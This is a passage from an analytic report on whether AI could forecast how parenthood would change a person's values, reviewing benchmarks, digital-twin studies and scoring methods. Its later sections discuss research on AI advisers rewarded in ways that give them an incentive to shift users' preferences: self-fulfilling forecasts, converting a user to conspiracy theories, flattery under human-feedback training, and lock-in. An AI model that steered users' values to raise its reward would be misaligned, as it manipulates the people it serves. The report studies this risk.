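Marchegiani's charge that the P4 is unnecessary seems too quick. Hundreds of small choices might together suggest how Alice weighs independence against survival, even if none of them is worth quoting, and a model might combine them better than a relative reading excerpts. Her charge that the P4 is misleading is stronger. She says there is currently no reliable way to trace a fine-tuned model's answer to particular items in the patient's data, so the family can't tell whether the answer came from Alice's own words or from a guess.

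An AI that searched Maya's messages would find years of enthusiasm about travel and several explanations of why she doesn't want children, all of which she already knows. It would find nothing written by her later self, so to forecast her new values it must rely on patterns in other people, like the P4 in the second version of Alice's case. This matters less for Maya than for Alice. Marchegiani wants the P4 to reflect Alice's own values because it helps others choose on her behalf. Maya can choose for herself and only wants to know what is likely to happen, and patterns in other parents are good evidence for that if they are reliable. But text from the internet is a poor sample of parents, and Maya could easily mistake a guess written in her own style for something the AI had discovered about her.

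### People who choose to have children

Even a careful survey of parents misses the people who never became parents, and they may differ from parents in ways that affect the forecast. Suppose 100 people look alike to the AI. Sixty have children, and 51 of them (85 per cent) are glad they did. The AI might tell the next similar person that they have an 85 per cent chance of being glad. But people who expect to enjoy parenthood are probably more likely to choose it. If only 16 of the 40 people without children (40 per cent) would have been glad to have them, the true rate for the whole group is (51 + 16) / 100, or 67 per cent.

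The AI could do better if it also knew who had wanted a child:

| Group | People | Glad, or would have been | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted a child and had one | 50 | 45 | 90% |
| Didn't want a child but had one | 10 | 6 | 60% |
| Had no child | 40 | 16 | 40% |
| Everyone | 100 | 67 | 67% |

Maya doesn't want a child, so the ten people in the second row tell her more than the other fifty parents do. This is a good reason to add personal data to a forecast, whatever one thinks of Villiger's dilemma. But even 60 per cent may be too high for her. Some of the ten may have gone along with a partner's wishes because they were already half open to the idea, and Maya may not be. The figure she would most like to know is probably close to the 40 per cent in the third row. No survey can measure it, since the people in that row never found out how they would have felt. (The error can also run the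 other way, for instance if many of the 40 longed for children and couldn't have them.)

### What a randomized trial would leave open

A randomized trial could in theory remove the selection effect by giving children to people chosen at random. It would be unethical, and Paul and Healy (2018) argue in *Transformative Treatments* that it still couldn't answer some of the most important questions.

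Researchers who study cause and effect cannot observe the same person both with and without a treatment, so they compare groups. If they assign people to two groups at random, the groups should be alike on average before the treatment, and a difference afterward shows the treatment's average effect.

Paul and Healy then imagine psychologists who randomly divide undergraduates into two groups and have a vampire bite the members of one. Later, the bitten students all report richer lives and say they would never go back, while the others haven't changed their views. The bite replaced the bitten students' human preferences with vampire preferences, which a vampire's life then satisfied, so their reports don't show that they had secretly wanted to be vampires all along.

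In the vampire case, we know from the story what happened. A second example is closer to real research. Students randomly assigned to an introductory economics course come out more selfish than students who didn't take it. The course may have indoctrinated them, or it may have given them the tools to make choices they had always wanted to make, revealing selfishness that was already there. The trial would produce the same difference in either case. Researchers could measure selfishness beforehand and randomize separately within the high, middle and low scorers, but this would only give them averages for narrower groups. The students' own testimony wouldn't settle the question either. Those who say the course educated them may have been indoctrinated, and those who say it changed them may not want to admit that they were foolish before.

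Similarly, if a trial of parenthood found that 67 people in 100 were glad, it wouldn't show how many had discovered something they always wanted rather than acquired new wants. The AI could therefore tell Maya that she would probably come to value family life above her plans, but it couldn't infer from the trial that she already does without realizing it.

Paul and Healy also think that a transformative treatment spoils the comparison between the groups. They liken such a treatment to an experiment in which an assistant pushes the subjects out of a side door and ushers in different people before the final test. They mean that the core of a parent's character may have been replaced, not that the parent is literally a different person. In that case, the childless group no longer shows what the parents would have been like without children.

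This seems to go too far. With random assignment, it is reasonable to expect that the parents would on average have turned out like the childless group if they hadn't had children, however much the children changed them. So the trial could measure how far parenthood shifts people's values, which is what the AI needs to predict. It couldn't measure how much parenthood improves people's lives by a constant standard. If the parents rated their lives at 8 out of 10 and the childless group rated theirs at 6, parenthood wouldn't necessarily have made life 2 points better, because the childless group might have given the parents' lives a 4. Paul and Healy present their conclusion as a challenge to find better methods, and they point out that research continued despite the older problem that we can't observe the same person both with and without a treatment.

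### Whether there is a settled fact to predict

The table above assumes that each of the 40 childless people either would or wouldn't have been glad to be a parent. There may be no such fact about some of them. Much depends on the particular child, as Paul and Villiger both point out, and that child doesn't exist yet. Suppose Maya would put family first with 7 in 10 of the children she might have. Then the best forecast that even an AI with unlimited data about her could make is 70 per cent.

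This kind of indeterminacy limits the AI's confidence without making its forecasts useless. The 40 per cent figure could mean that 16 of the 40 people would have been glad with any child, or that each of them had a 40 per cent chance of being glad. The average is the same either way. But an AI that told Maya it was 95 per cent sure would be claiming to know something that isn't yet true or false.

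Maya's later values would also depend on her surroundings. McCoy and Ullman (2019), in *Transformative Decisions and Their Discontents*, point out that a transformative experience changes the company people keep and the demands on their time as well as the people themselves. People predicting behaviour tend to give too much weight to character and too little to circumstances. An AI needn't share this bias, but it would have to predict Maya's job, her childcare and how much her partner helps. Since she can partly decide these, a useful forecast would have to be conditional. The AI might tell her that she would probably keep her interest in working abroad if she and her partner shared the childcare equally, and lose it if she did most of it alone.

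McCoy and Ullman raise a deeper doubt by suggesting that people may never have had the stable preferences that Paul says a transformative experience changes. Psychologists have found that people often don't have a preference until someone asks for one. In one study, researchers asked some people whether they would pay $10 to attend a professor's poetry reading, and others whether they would attend if they were paid $10. Those asked about paying then saw the reading as a more positive experience. In other studies, people's preference between two gambles reversed depending on whether they had to choose one or say how much they would pay for each.

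If this is true of family and work, an AI might be unable to forecast Maya's answer accurately without knowing how the question would be worded and when she would be asked. As a mother, she might rank family first when a friend has just asked about her daughter's birthday, and work first on the day of a promotion. But poetry readings and laboratory gambles are weak evidence about core values, because few people have thought much about either. A parent of ten years has made thousands of choices between a child and other things. Those choices would give Maya's priorities some stability, even if her overall ranking of family and work remained vague. The AI would probably do better to predict particular changes, such as which postings she would turn down, than that ranking.

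Checking the forecast would still be difficult. If Maya stays childless, nobody will learn whether it was right. If she has a child, her answer will show how having one child affected her in one set of circumstances. Researchers can test the AI's method on many people who became parents, but most of them chose to have children, which Maya would not currently choose.

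## How accurate such forecasts have been

An AI's forecast is useful to Maya only if it is more accurate than her own guess about how she would change and simple rules such as assuming that she won't. Researchers have studied people's guesses about themselves for some time. Tests of AI are more recent, and most involve predicting something easier than Maya's later values, such as a person's present preferences or the ordinary, gradual changes everyone goes through.

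### What people predict about themselves

People seem to underestimate how much they will change. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013), in *The End of History Illusion*, measured the personalities, values and preferences of more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68, and asked them how much they had changed in the past decade or expected to change in the next. Young, middle-aged and older people all believed that they had changed a lot but would change relatively little in the future. This is mostly evidence about ordinary, gradual change, although many of those decades must have included a marriage or a birth.

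Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, objected that the finding relies on people's memories of their past selves. If 40-year-olds exaggerate how much they have changed since 30, the 30-year-olds may be correctly predicting how much they will change. The researchers had tried to rule this out by comparing their results with measured changes in a separate sample of 3,808 adults, but that comparison covered personality and not values.

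Part of the gap that Quoidbach and colleagues found may also have a statistical explanation. Suppose Maya thinks she is equally likely to move 2 points toward family or 2 points toward independence over the next ten years. Her best single prediction is no change, although she is certain to change by 2 points. Ten years later, she would correctly report a change of 2. Her prediction and her report would differ without any illusion, because she knew that she would change but not in which direction. This explanation doesn't make people's predictions any more useful, since Maya can't tell from a prediction of zero which way she will go.

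Another person's report can help more than imagination. In a 2009 paper in *Science*, Daniel Gilbert and colleagues had undergraduates predict how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date. The students predicted better when they knew only how much another student had enjoyed a date with the same person than when they had information about that person. They wrongly believed that the information would have helped them more. This supports the idea behind the Mystery Closet and gives Maya a reason to listen to parents even if she can't imagine their lives. But the students were predicting a brief feeling, and a five-minute date is unlikely to change the values by which they judge it.

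### What researchers have measured in parents

If parenthood changed everyone's values in much the same way, forecasting would be easy. Studies that compare people before and after having a child don't find this. *An exploratory analysis of changes in work values among nurses* compares how much 199 nurses valued four aspects of work before their first pregnancy and at the time of the survey:

| Work value | Less important | No change | More important | Average change (Cohen's d) |
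|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | 74 | 81 | 44 | 0.13 |
| Extrinsic | 74 | 67 | 58 | 0.02 |
| Social | 64 | 83 | 52 | 0.06 |
| Prestige | 74 | 85 | 40 | 0.22 |

Cohen's d expresses the average change as a fraction of a standard deviation, and 0.2 is conventionally considered small. Every average fell, but only the fall in prestige was statistically significant. The average for extrinsic values hardly moved, so a forecast of "no change" would have been right about the group, but 132 of the 199 nurses, about two thirds, changed their answers.

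Some of those individual changes are probably noise, because people don't answer a questionnaire identically twice even when nothing has happened in between. The wording also suggests that the nurses may have recalled their earlier values after becoming mothers, in which case Jarrett's objection would apply again. Without a group of childless nurses of the same age, nobody can tell how much of the change came from having children.

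Personality changes are also small on average. *Do AI Personas Grow?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) draws on reviews of long-running studies to list how people's traits tend to change after major life events, and takes 0.05 to 0.20 standard deviations as a typical size for these changes. After a birth, for example, extraversion and conscientiousness tend to fall.

These averages don't refute Paul, because large changes in opposite directions can cancel out. A general questionnaire may also miss what matters most to a parent, such as attachment to one particular child. But the averages are evidence against an AI's confident prediction that almost every new parent will change dramatically. To predict that Maya would come to put family first, the AI needs evidence about people like her, not just the common belief that children change everything.

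Good evidence of this kind is scarce. *The impact of parenthood on environmental attitudes and behaviour* notes that the vast majority of research in its field compares parents with non-parents at a single time. That design can't separate the effect of having a child from existing differences between the groups. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* explains that comparing age groups has a similar weakness, because older people have also lived through different wars, recessions and other public events.

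### Predicting what happens in real lives

Even life events, which are easier to verify than a person's values, have proved hard to predict. In the Fragile Families Challenge, which Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020, 160 teams used detailed data going back to a child's birth to predict six outcomes for the family when the child was 15, such as the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. The best entries weren't very accurate, and they were only slightly better than a simple statistical model using a few variables.

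Newer methods do better on a different task. In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) wrote out the life histories of 65,606 people as lists of events in ordinary words, using data from a German household survey that has run since 1984. They trained a language model on four fifths of these people and tested it on the rest. Given a person's history up to some point, the model predicted the type of the next event correctly 61.6 per cent of the time, compared with 58.2 per cent for the best conventional method. The gap was much larger when the predicted age also had to be right, at 35.3 per cent against 15.0 per cent.

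So most of the improvement was in timing. When Liu and colleagues named a type of event and asked the model when it would next happen to someone, its answer was off by 4.23 years on average. The model also produces one future at a time and doesn't give reliable probabilities. For Maya, "first child at 34" would be much less useful than an estimated 20 per cent chance of having a child.

More importantly, a correct forecast that Maya will have a child does not show what she will value once she has one. Liu and colleagues did have the model reconstruct people's incomes and satisfaction from their life events. It reproduced the "motherhood penalty", in which women's income drops when a child is born and recovers slowly while men's keeps rising. But that is a pattern in groups, and Liu and colleagues say it is unclear how much such patterns come from the survey data and how much from stereotypes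 in the model's original training text. A forecast of a mother's priorities would have the same problem.

### Digital twins and their human originals

To forecast how parenthood would change Maya, a digital twin should first be able to answer as she would today. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested whether twins could do this for real people in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They built each twin by giving a language model one person's answers to more than 500 questions about their background, personality, abilities and economic preferences. They then ran 19 new studies on subjects from politics to luxury goods with 1,784 of these people, and asked the twins the same questions.

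Peng and colleagues scored the twins in two ways. The first was accuracy, which is 1 minus the average distance between a person's answer and the twin's, as a share of the scale's range. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 0.833. The second was the correlation, across people, between their answers and their twins' answers. It is high if the twins of people with unusually high answers also give unusually high ones.

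| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None, with answers picked at random | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None, with the language model answering | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The accuracy of 0.748 is only slightly higher than the 0.734 reached by a model with no information about the person. Adding hundreds of answers about personality and economic preferences to facts like age, income and religion barely improved accuracy. The added answers improved the correlation more, but it was still low at 0.197, which means that the twins' answers account for about 4 per cent of the differences between people.

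Earlier tests of digital twins had looked far more promising. One, based on two-hour interviews, reported that the twins predicted people's answers 85 per cent as accurately as people reproduced their own. Peng and colleagues point out that this research calculated correlations across questions for each person, rather than across people for each question. A twin of Maya could score well on the first measure by giving the answers almost anyone would give, such as preferring a pay rise to a pay cut, without capturing anything particular to her.

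A perfect correlation is unrealistic because people's own answers vary from day to day, and other ways of building twins may work better. But these twins only had to reproduce present answers, not predict future ones. If a model barely captures how Maya differs from other women now, a simulation of her after ten years of parenthood will mostly describe an average mother.

### Choices between treatments

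Language models have done better at predicting medical choices, at least those of simulated patients. In *Using Artificial Intelligence to Predict Patient's Preferences*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues gave GPT-4 some of the choices that 50 simulated cancer patients had made between pairs of treatments. It correctly predicted about 70 per cent of their other choices, where guessing would get 50 per cent. In a second study, *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, they used 605 simulated patients choosing between donor kidneys. GPT-4 correctly predicted 75.5 per cent of the choices after seeing one earlier choice by the same patient, and 80.0 per cent after seeing five.

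The small improvement from one choice to five suggests that much of GPT-4's success came from predicting what most patients would want. Nearly everyone would choose a kidney that works for longer and arrives sooner. The patients were also easier to predict than real ones. The researchers generated them from a statistical model of real patients' answers, which gives each simulated patient a fixed weight for things like waiting time. A real patient might weigh these differently after a year on dialysis.

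GPT-4's stated confidence was encouragingly close to its accuracy. Given five earlier choices, its confidence averaged about 79 per cent, and it was right 80 per cent of the time. An adviser needs this calibration, but a model could achieve it on average while being equally confident in its good and bad predictions. Like the twins, GPT-4 was predicting present preferences. Neither study looked at how a transplant or a cancer diagnosis would change what a patient cared about.

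### The value behind a choice

Even an AI that predicts Maya's choices well could misunderstand why she makes them. She might accept every posting abroad because she likes travelling, or because she values not having to answer to anyone. Both explanations fit her record, but they have different implications for parenthood, because she could still travel with a child but would then have someone to answer to.

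Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Value Benchmark*, tested whether models predict a user's choices from the user's moral values or from superficial features that accompany them. They showed each model up to 40 choices by an invented user in which a moral value always went with a superficial feature. For instance, the user might always prefer an AI agent that avoided harm and wrote formally over one that was fair and wrote informally. The model then had to predict whether the user would choose a harm-avoiding agent that wrote informally or a fair one that wrote formally. On average, nine models followed the value in only 30 per cent of trials, compared with the 50 per cent expected from random picks. Explicitly telling them to follow the deeper value raised this to 33 per cent, and having them reason step by step before answering lowered it to 25 per cent.

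The models weren't strictly wrong, because the earlier choices supported both predictions equally. Real choices would usually contain more clues, and the newest of the nine models dates from April 2025. But the models did favour the superficial explanation, which could be a serious fault in a forecaster. An AI that mistook Maya for a keen traveller might tell her that family-friendly postings would remove most of the conflict between parenthood and her present values, when they would remove very little of it.

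### Preferences that change after a life event

The studies so far held people's preferences fixed. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) uses 360 invented users whose preferences change to test whether an AI assistant notices.

A language model invented a life event for a user, together with new values for two to five related preferences. Language models then wrote six months of conversations between the user and an assistant. The user mentions the event in one conversation without saying what they now prefer, though later conversations may show the new preference. One user, a restaurant owner in Philadelphia, likes comforting stories when she talks about a breakup in September. Two months later, after several upheavals, she prefers step-by-step plans. On the night before a public debate in December, she asks for a confidence boost, and the model being tested has to choose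 among five replies. The right one is a three-step plan, and another is a vivid story that suits her old preference.

Li and colleagues tested five models on 45,006 questions without giving the models the full history. They kept only the 4,245 questions that all five got wrong, to exclude any that a model could answer from the wording of the replies alone. Of the remaining questions, 59 per cent concerned a preference that had changed.

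They then tested 25 models with the full history. The average score was 26.3 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for guessing, and the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 52.8 per cent. Ten models did worse than guessing, which is possible because the filter keeps questions whose wording points to a wrong answer. The scores are therefore a poor guide to how often an assistant would fail in ordinary use.

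On average, the models scored 25.1 per cent on the test when the preference had changed and 27.9 per cent when it hadn't, so change accounts for only a small part of their difficulty. When they got a changed preference wrong, they picked the old one 29.2 per cent of the time. Evenly spread mistakes would have made this 25 per cent. Li and colleagues treat the excess as a sign that models keep choosing outdated preferences, but it comes almost entirely from the questions written by one of the three models that generated the test. The rate was 38.2 per cent on those questions, and 25.7 and 24.6 per cent on those written by the other two.

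Li and colleagues got better evidence from a follow-up with two newer models. For 200 of the questions, they compared the full history with a short version containing only the relevant conversations, and with that short version plus one sentence in which the user states the new preference.

| Input | GPT-6 Astra: correct | GPT-6 Astra: chose old preference | Gemini 4 Argon: correct | Gemini 4 Argon: chose old preference |
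|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 28.5% | 29.5% | 63.5% | 19.5% |
| Relevant conversations only | 27.0% | 38.0% | 58.0% | 23.5% |
| Relevant conversations and a statement of the change | 49.0% | 24.5% | 69.0% | 17.0% |

Neither model did better when given only the relevant conversations, so the difficulty wasn't in finding them. Both models still chose the old preference in more than half of their wrong answers. The conversations described the event, but the models didn't infer what followed from it. Gemini 4 Argon did more than twice as well as GPT-6 Astra, however, which suggests that this failure isn't a fixed limit of language models.

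GPT-6 Astra also got about half of the questions wrong after the user had stated the answer. Some of the replies may not have expressed the intended preference clearly. In a separate check, the two models read replies one at a time and identified the intended preference about 82 per cent of the time.

Li and colleagues checked whether the questions had sensible answers by giving 60 of them to human annotators. Three people read each user's profile, the old preference and what the user had said about the life event, then chose the new preference from five options. The majority chose the intended answer for 86.7 per cent of the questions, and all three did for 70 per cent. These figures aren't a human score on the full test, because the annotators knew which preference was in question and what it used to be, and they didn't have to read six months of conversation.

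Their agreement shows that people share an idea of what someone would want after a given event, but it doesn't show that real people would come to want it. A language model invented each change along with a reason for it, so the invented users change in ways that make a good story. A real restaurant owner might go through the same autumn and still like comforting stories, or she might stop wanting advice from an AI at all. If Maya were one of the invented users, a baby would almost certainly make her put family first, so a model could answer such questions perfectly by learning what people expect of mothers.

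*HorizonBench* also tests whether an AI can recognize a change that has already happened, usually in how a user likes an assistant to talk. Maya's AI would have to predict a change in her core values before the event, without hints from anything she wrote afterward.

### Simulated people before and after a birth

Wang and colleagues tested whether language models can simulate how life events change a person. They had 11 models play the same 100 invented characters. Each character filled in a standard personality questionnaire before and after reflecting on a life event such as childbirth, divorce or retirement.

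Research on humans gives an expected direction of change for 27 combinations of an event and a trait. The models' combined results matched that direction for 14 combinations and went the opposite way for 13, about what chance would produce. After a birth, characters became less extraverted more often than they became more extraverted, as expected. But conscientiousness rose in 33 per cent of them and fell in 22 per cent, whereas in people it tends to fall. Every model made retired characters more conscientious, although real retirees tend to become less so. These mismatches may arise because models reproduce a popular idea of how events improve people.

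The characters also reacted too uniformly. The typical spread of their changes was 0.19 points on a five-point scale, which Wang and colleagues compare with a spread of 0.5 to 0.8 in human samples. The human range may describe how much people's traits differ rather than how much their changes differ, so the true gap could be smaller. The result is still worrying, because the nurses changed in both directions. In a further test with eight models, changes on the questionnaire were barely correlated (0.003 to 0.105) with changes in what the characters chose in ten everyday situations.

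Wang and colleagues also report that only 11 to 16 per cent of the characters' changes were realistic in size. This is less damaging than it sounds, because the range they counted as realistic describes average changes in groups, and most real people's changes would fall outside it too.

Of the AI tests here, this one comes closest to testing a transformative experience, since it includes childbirth. But it measures personality, not values, and its characters don't correspond to real people, so its simulations can only be checked against group trends. *Beyond Static Snapshots* (2026) also predicts only group trends, training models to predict how groups in China and the United States will answer the next wave of a values survey. Because it forecasts ordinary changes in a group's values, even a perfect score would not show whether a model could predict one person's values after the birth of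 a child.

### The missing test

No one seems to have published a study in which an AI forecast real individuals' values before a major life event and researchers checked the forecasts afterward. The closest is a survey that Li and colleagues ran to make their invented users more realistic. For 13 weeks, 160 people rated 52 everyday preferences about every two weeks and predicted their own future ratings. They also described a new experience they had planned for the next two weeks and rated six preferences it might affect, both before and after the experience.

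In 17.5 per cent of the 470 events with complete data, two to five of the six ratings changed by at least 3 points on a seven-point scale. This figure includes any changes that would have happened without the events. Most of the experiences were on a much smaller scale than having a child, and 87 per cent of the participants worked in data annotation or AI training. Li and colleagues have released the data, so someone could soon test whether an AI predicts these ratings better than the participants did, which would be a good first test of predicting short-term drift.

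To test a forecast like Maya's, researchers would need to recruit several thousand childless adults, including many who don't want children. They would ask about specific trade-offs between work and family, and repeat the questions several times in the first year to learn how much the answers vary when nothing important happens. The AI would then make two forecasts for each person, one with a child and one without, and the participants would make their own predictions. Everyone would answer the questions again at set intervals for at least five years, and researchers would compare new parents' answers with the earlier forecasts.

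One way to score the forecasts is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Here *N* is the number of people, *p* is the predicted probability that a person will put family first, and *o* is 1 if they do and 0 if they don't. Lower scores are better. Suppose that 60 per cent of the new parents end up putting family first. Someone who knew only this could forecast 0.6 for everyone and score 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. Suppose also that the AI forecasts 0.8 for half of the parents and 0.4 for the other half, and these rates prove correct. It would score 0.16 on the first half and 0.24 on the second, or 0.20 overall.

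The difference between 0.8 and 0.4 might be decisive for Maya, even though the improvement from 0.24 to 0.20 looks small. Comparison with a simple rule is essential, as the digital twin results showed. The AI should also have to beat the participants' own predictions, a forecast of no change, and a statistical model that uses only age, income and whether the person wants a child. Otherwise, it might score well just by predicting what is typical of parents.

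Researchers could try a quicker version with existing data. The New Zealand Attitudes and Values Study has followed a national sample since 2009. *Does having children increase environmental concern?* (Milfont, Poortinga and Sibley, 2020) used the survey's first seven waves to study people's environmental attitudes before and after a birth. Researchers could give an AI only the answers people gave before having a child and have it predict their later ones. Privacy rules would make this harder. Liu and colleagues had to run their model on the university's own computers because the German survey's data couldn't go to an outside company, a restriction that would rule out most of the strongest models. Existing surveys may also lack the personal writing that an AI would use to tell Maya apart from other women her age.

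Neither version would include many people like Maya. If 3,000 of the participants didn't want children and 5 per cent of them had one within five years, there would be 150 parents to learn from. Some of them would have changed their minds first, so the most useful cases would be unplanned pregnancies among people who still didn't want a child.

The researchers would also have to keep the AI's forecasts secret from the participants until the study ends, because reading a forecast could help make it come true. For example, someone who reads that she would come to love family life might begin to want it for that reason.

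## How a forecast can change the preferences it predicts

Suppose Maya reads the AI's forecast that, if she became a parent, she would come to value family life above her present plans. A few months later she turns down a posting in Lima, partly because those plans now feel temporary, and starts spending weekends with her sister's baby. Two years later she has a daughter. On evenings when she can't tell whether she is contented or just tired, she remembers the forecast and decides this must be the contentment it described. After ten years she puts family first. The AI may have been right because it knew a lot about people like her, because she had read the forecast, or both.

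The forecast may have made Maya more likely to have a child, but that alone couldn't make it true, because it only concerned what she would value if she had one. Her becoming a parent just makes it possible to test the forecast. But her habit of using the forecast to interpret her own feelings could help produce the values it predicted. A forecast could also make itself false if Maya resented it and clung to her travels to prove it wrong.

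*Constructive Alignment* reviews research in which people who have chosen between two options often come to value the chosen one more and the rejected one less, mostly when their original preferences were weak or uncertain. Maya's wish to stay childless is firm, but she can't have a settled view of how she would rank a child she has never met against her work, so a forecast might have more effect on that ranking.

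### A predictor rewarded for being right

In *Personalized Patient Preference Predictors are Neither Technically Feasible nor Ethically Desirable*, Sharadin sets out a worry he developed earlier in *Predicting and Preferring* (2024). Training rewards a predictor for accuracy, whether it becomes accurate by learning more about people or by making them easier to predict. Some preferences are easier to predict than others, so if predictions affect what people want, training will favour predictions that move people toward the more predictable preferences.

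Sharadin compares preference predictors to the recommendation engines of video platforms. He cites research on users who came to prefer extreme videos after the platform recommended material based on milder ones, though he says why this happens is an open technical question. He thinks the harm is fairly small for preferences about short videos but serious for preferences about medical treatment.

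The P4 is an odd target for his argument, because an unconscious patient never hears the prediction, so it can't change what she wants. The argument does apply if she recovers and the developers count her approval of the treatment as a success, or if healthy people consult the predictor. The argument fits Maya's case much better, because she hears the forecast and has years to act on it.

The AI's incentive to influence people also depends on how developers train it. If it learns only from parents who never saw a forecast, changing people can't improve its score in training. Its forecasts might still change Maya, but training wouldn't have selected them for that effect. The incentive appears when developers keep training the AI on people who read its earlier forecasts. Sharadin says researchers have no technique for assuring us that a system lacks this incentive. That seems too strong for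 an AI trained only on parents who never saw a forecast, but fair for one that learns from its own users.

A forecast's error can fall without any gain in knowledge. For example, suppose 100 people become parents, and 60 of them would put family first if they never saw a forecast. The AI gives everyone the same probability of putting family first, and the Brier score from the previous section measures the error.

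| Forecast | Who reads it | Parents who put family first | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Nobody | 60 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | Nobody | 60 | 0.28 |
| 0.8 | Everyone | 80 | 0.16 |

If both forecasts stay secret, the forecast of 0.8 has a larger error than the forecast of 0.6. But if everyone reads the 0.8 forecast, and 20 parents who would have ranked something else first adopt the predicted priority, its error falls to 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. This is lower than the error of a forecaster who knew the original rate, and the AI looks perfectly calibrated even though it has no more information about parents than before.

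If people were so suggestible that the share who put family first always matched the forecast *p*, the error would be p × (1 − p). That is 0.24 for a forecast of 0.6, 0.16 for 0.8, and 0 for 1. It is also 0 for a forecast of 0, so the AI would do equally well by telling everyone that they would never put family first. Nobody is that suggestible, but if the share moves even slightly toward the forecast, the AI can lower its error by forecasting a little more than 0.6.

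Researchers could detect this influence by withholding the forecast from a random half of the parents. The difference between 60 and 80 per cent would show how much the forecast had changed people. If they also scored the AI only on the parents who hadn't read the forecast, it couldn't raise its score by influencing people, though its forecasts could still influence the parents who read them.

### Rewards from a person the AI can change

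Developers might instead reward an AI adviser for satisfying people. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, analyse what happens when the AI can affect the preferences that supply its reward. At each step *t*, the person is in a cognitive state θ, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI's action can change both the world and θ. Write r(θ, t) for how someone in state θ would rate what happens at step *t*. The AI maximizes the sum of these ratings, so its designers have to decide whose ratings to add up:

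| Whose ratings count | What the AI maximizes |
|---|---|
| The person as they are at each step | Σ r(θ_t, t) |
| The person as they are at the end | Σ r(θ_H, t) |
| The person as they were at the start | Σ r(θ_0, t) |

Here θ_0 is the person's state at the start, θ_t their state at step *t*, and θ_H their state after the last step.

An AI that maximizes the sum of a person's ratings at each moment can raise the total by changing that person's preferences, even though nobody else's opinion counts. In Carroll and colleagues' main example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob rates this at −100 before he believes them, but it turns him into a believer, and he then rates seeing more of them at +100. The total is 0 after two steps and 100 after three, so an AI that plans at least three steps ahead will convert Bob and keep him converted. Recommender systems that maximize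 clicks over time have roughly this goal, because a click records what the user wants at that moment.

If only the final Bob's ratings count, converting him becomes worthwhile even sooner, because the converted Bob gives +100 to the step that his earlier self hated. Carroll and colleagues liken this to the usual way of training chatbots on human feedback, in which people compare answers after reading them. An answer can score well by flattering or persuading the person who rates it.

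Using the initial Bob's ratings protects him if he starts out unconvinced. If he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the AI will keep him one, and if he drifts away it will try to bring him back, whatever he then wants. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. Their other example, adapted from Parfit, concerns Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet but who would dislike the life once he had it. An AI that serves the initial Derek encourages him to become a poet and then to remain one, even though he rates each further step at −10.

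In this model, the AI can choose what forecast to give Maya based on how it affects the total. In the invented utilities at the start of this report, her later self rates parenthood at an expected 48, while a Maya who stays childless rates her life at 20. An AI rewarded according to the ratings of whichever Maya exists at the end could therefore gain by dwelling on happy parents and leaving out the 0.3 chance of a hard time. An AI rewarded according to her present self's ratings could gain by dwelling on the hard time and leaving out the happy parents.

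Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for changes that the person can't undo. If the average rating after the change is higher than the best average available without it, an AI rewarded according to the person's ratings at each moment has an incentive to bring the change about, provided it plans far enough ahead. Parenthood is close to irreversible, so the result could apply to it. Making the AI plan less far ahead doesn't solve the problem, because if it ignores the distrust that clickbait causes later, clickbait is its best next move.

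These proofs show that each goal fails in some possible case, assuming an AI that knows exactly how its actions change people. They don't show how often real systems behave this way. We also can't tell from the ratings alone that Bob's conversion is bad. Someone who hated practising the piano until they could play, then loved it, could give the same ratings as Bob. Carroll and colleagues likewise note that a different story with the same mathematics can make the influence look welcome. Because θ includes beliefs, even correcting Maya's mistake about the inherited illness would count as influencing her.

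### What short conversations have changed

Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested their simulated future selves on 192 Americans aged 18 to 28, each undecided between two options in a major decision. They randomly assigned participants to think the decision over as usual, to talk with a future self who had taken option A or option B, to talk with both, or to talk with both and a third who had taken an option the AI had devised. The conversations lasted about seven to ten minutes. Each future self was 30 years older and spoke in a clone of the participant's voice.

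| Condition | Outcome | With future selves | Control | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A only | Moved to A | 18.4% | 8.1% | 0.068 |
| Option B only | Moved to B | 15.4% | 5.3% | 0.054 |
| Both options | Moved to A or B | 34.2% | 10.8% | 0.015 |
| Both and a new option | Chose the new option | 20.0% | 2.7% | 0.019 |

The paper's abstract describes the effect of meeting a single future self as significant, but both results have p-values above the usual threshold of 0.05. The effect of meeting two is clearer, although it amounts to roughly 13 people changing their minds compared with 4, in groups of about 38. Some of them may have changed their minds just because they thought harder about the decision. The result for the new option is the least surprising, since the control group never heard an AI suggest one.

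The designers made each future self describe a life that had turned out well, and they warned users that it was a simulation, not a prediction. So the conversations could change people's choices without any evidence that the described lives were likely. Forecasts as inaccurate as those of most digital twins might also change people's choices. But the study measured only people's stated choices immediately after the conversations, not what they later did or came to value. Only 6 of the 192 decisions concerned relationships or family.

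In a later experiment on values, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026, *Deflecting the Value Compass*) had 200 American adults read three real dilemmas, write advice on each, and fill in part of a standard values questionnaire after each one. One dilemma was about a better job in a city where the person's partner didn't want to live. For the second dilemma, 150 participants first talked with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and the other 50 read a fixed text written by AI. The researchers had told the chatbots to help people think without recommending anything, and had not named any values in the instructions.

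The study measured how much weight people gave to personal values, such as achievement and independence, relative to social ones, such as tradition and care for others. Compared with the readers, those who talked with a chatbot shifted toward personal values by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale (0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations). After the third dilemma, which nobody discussed with an AI, the differences were between −0.06 and 0.08 and no longer significant. Most of the shift came from people giving higher ratings to values like achievement, and they didn't report caring much less about others.

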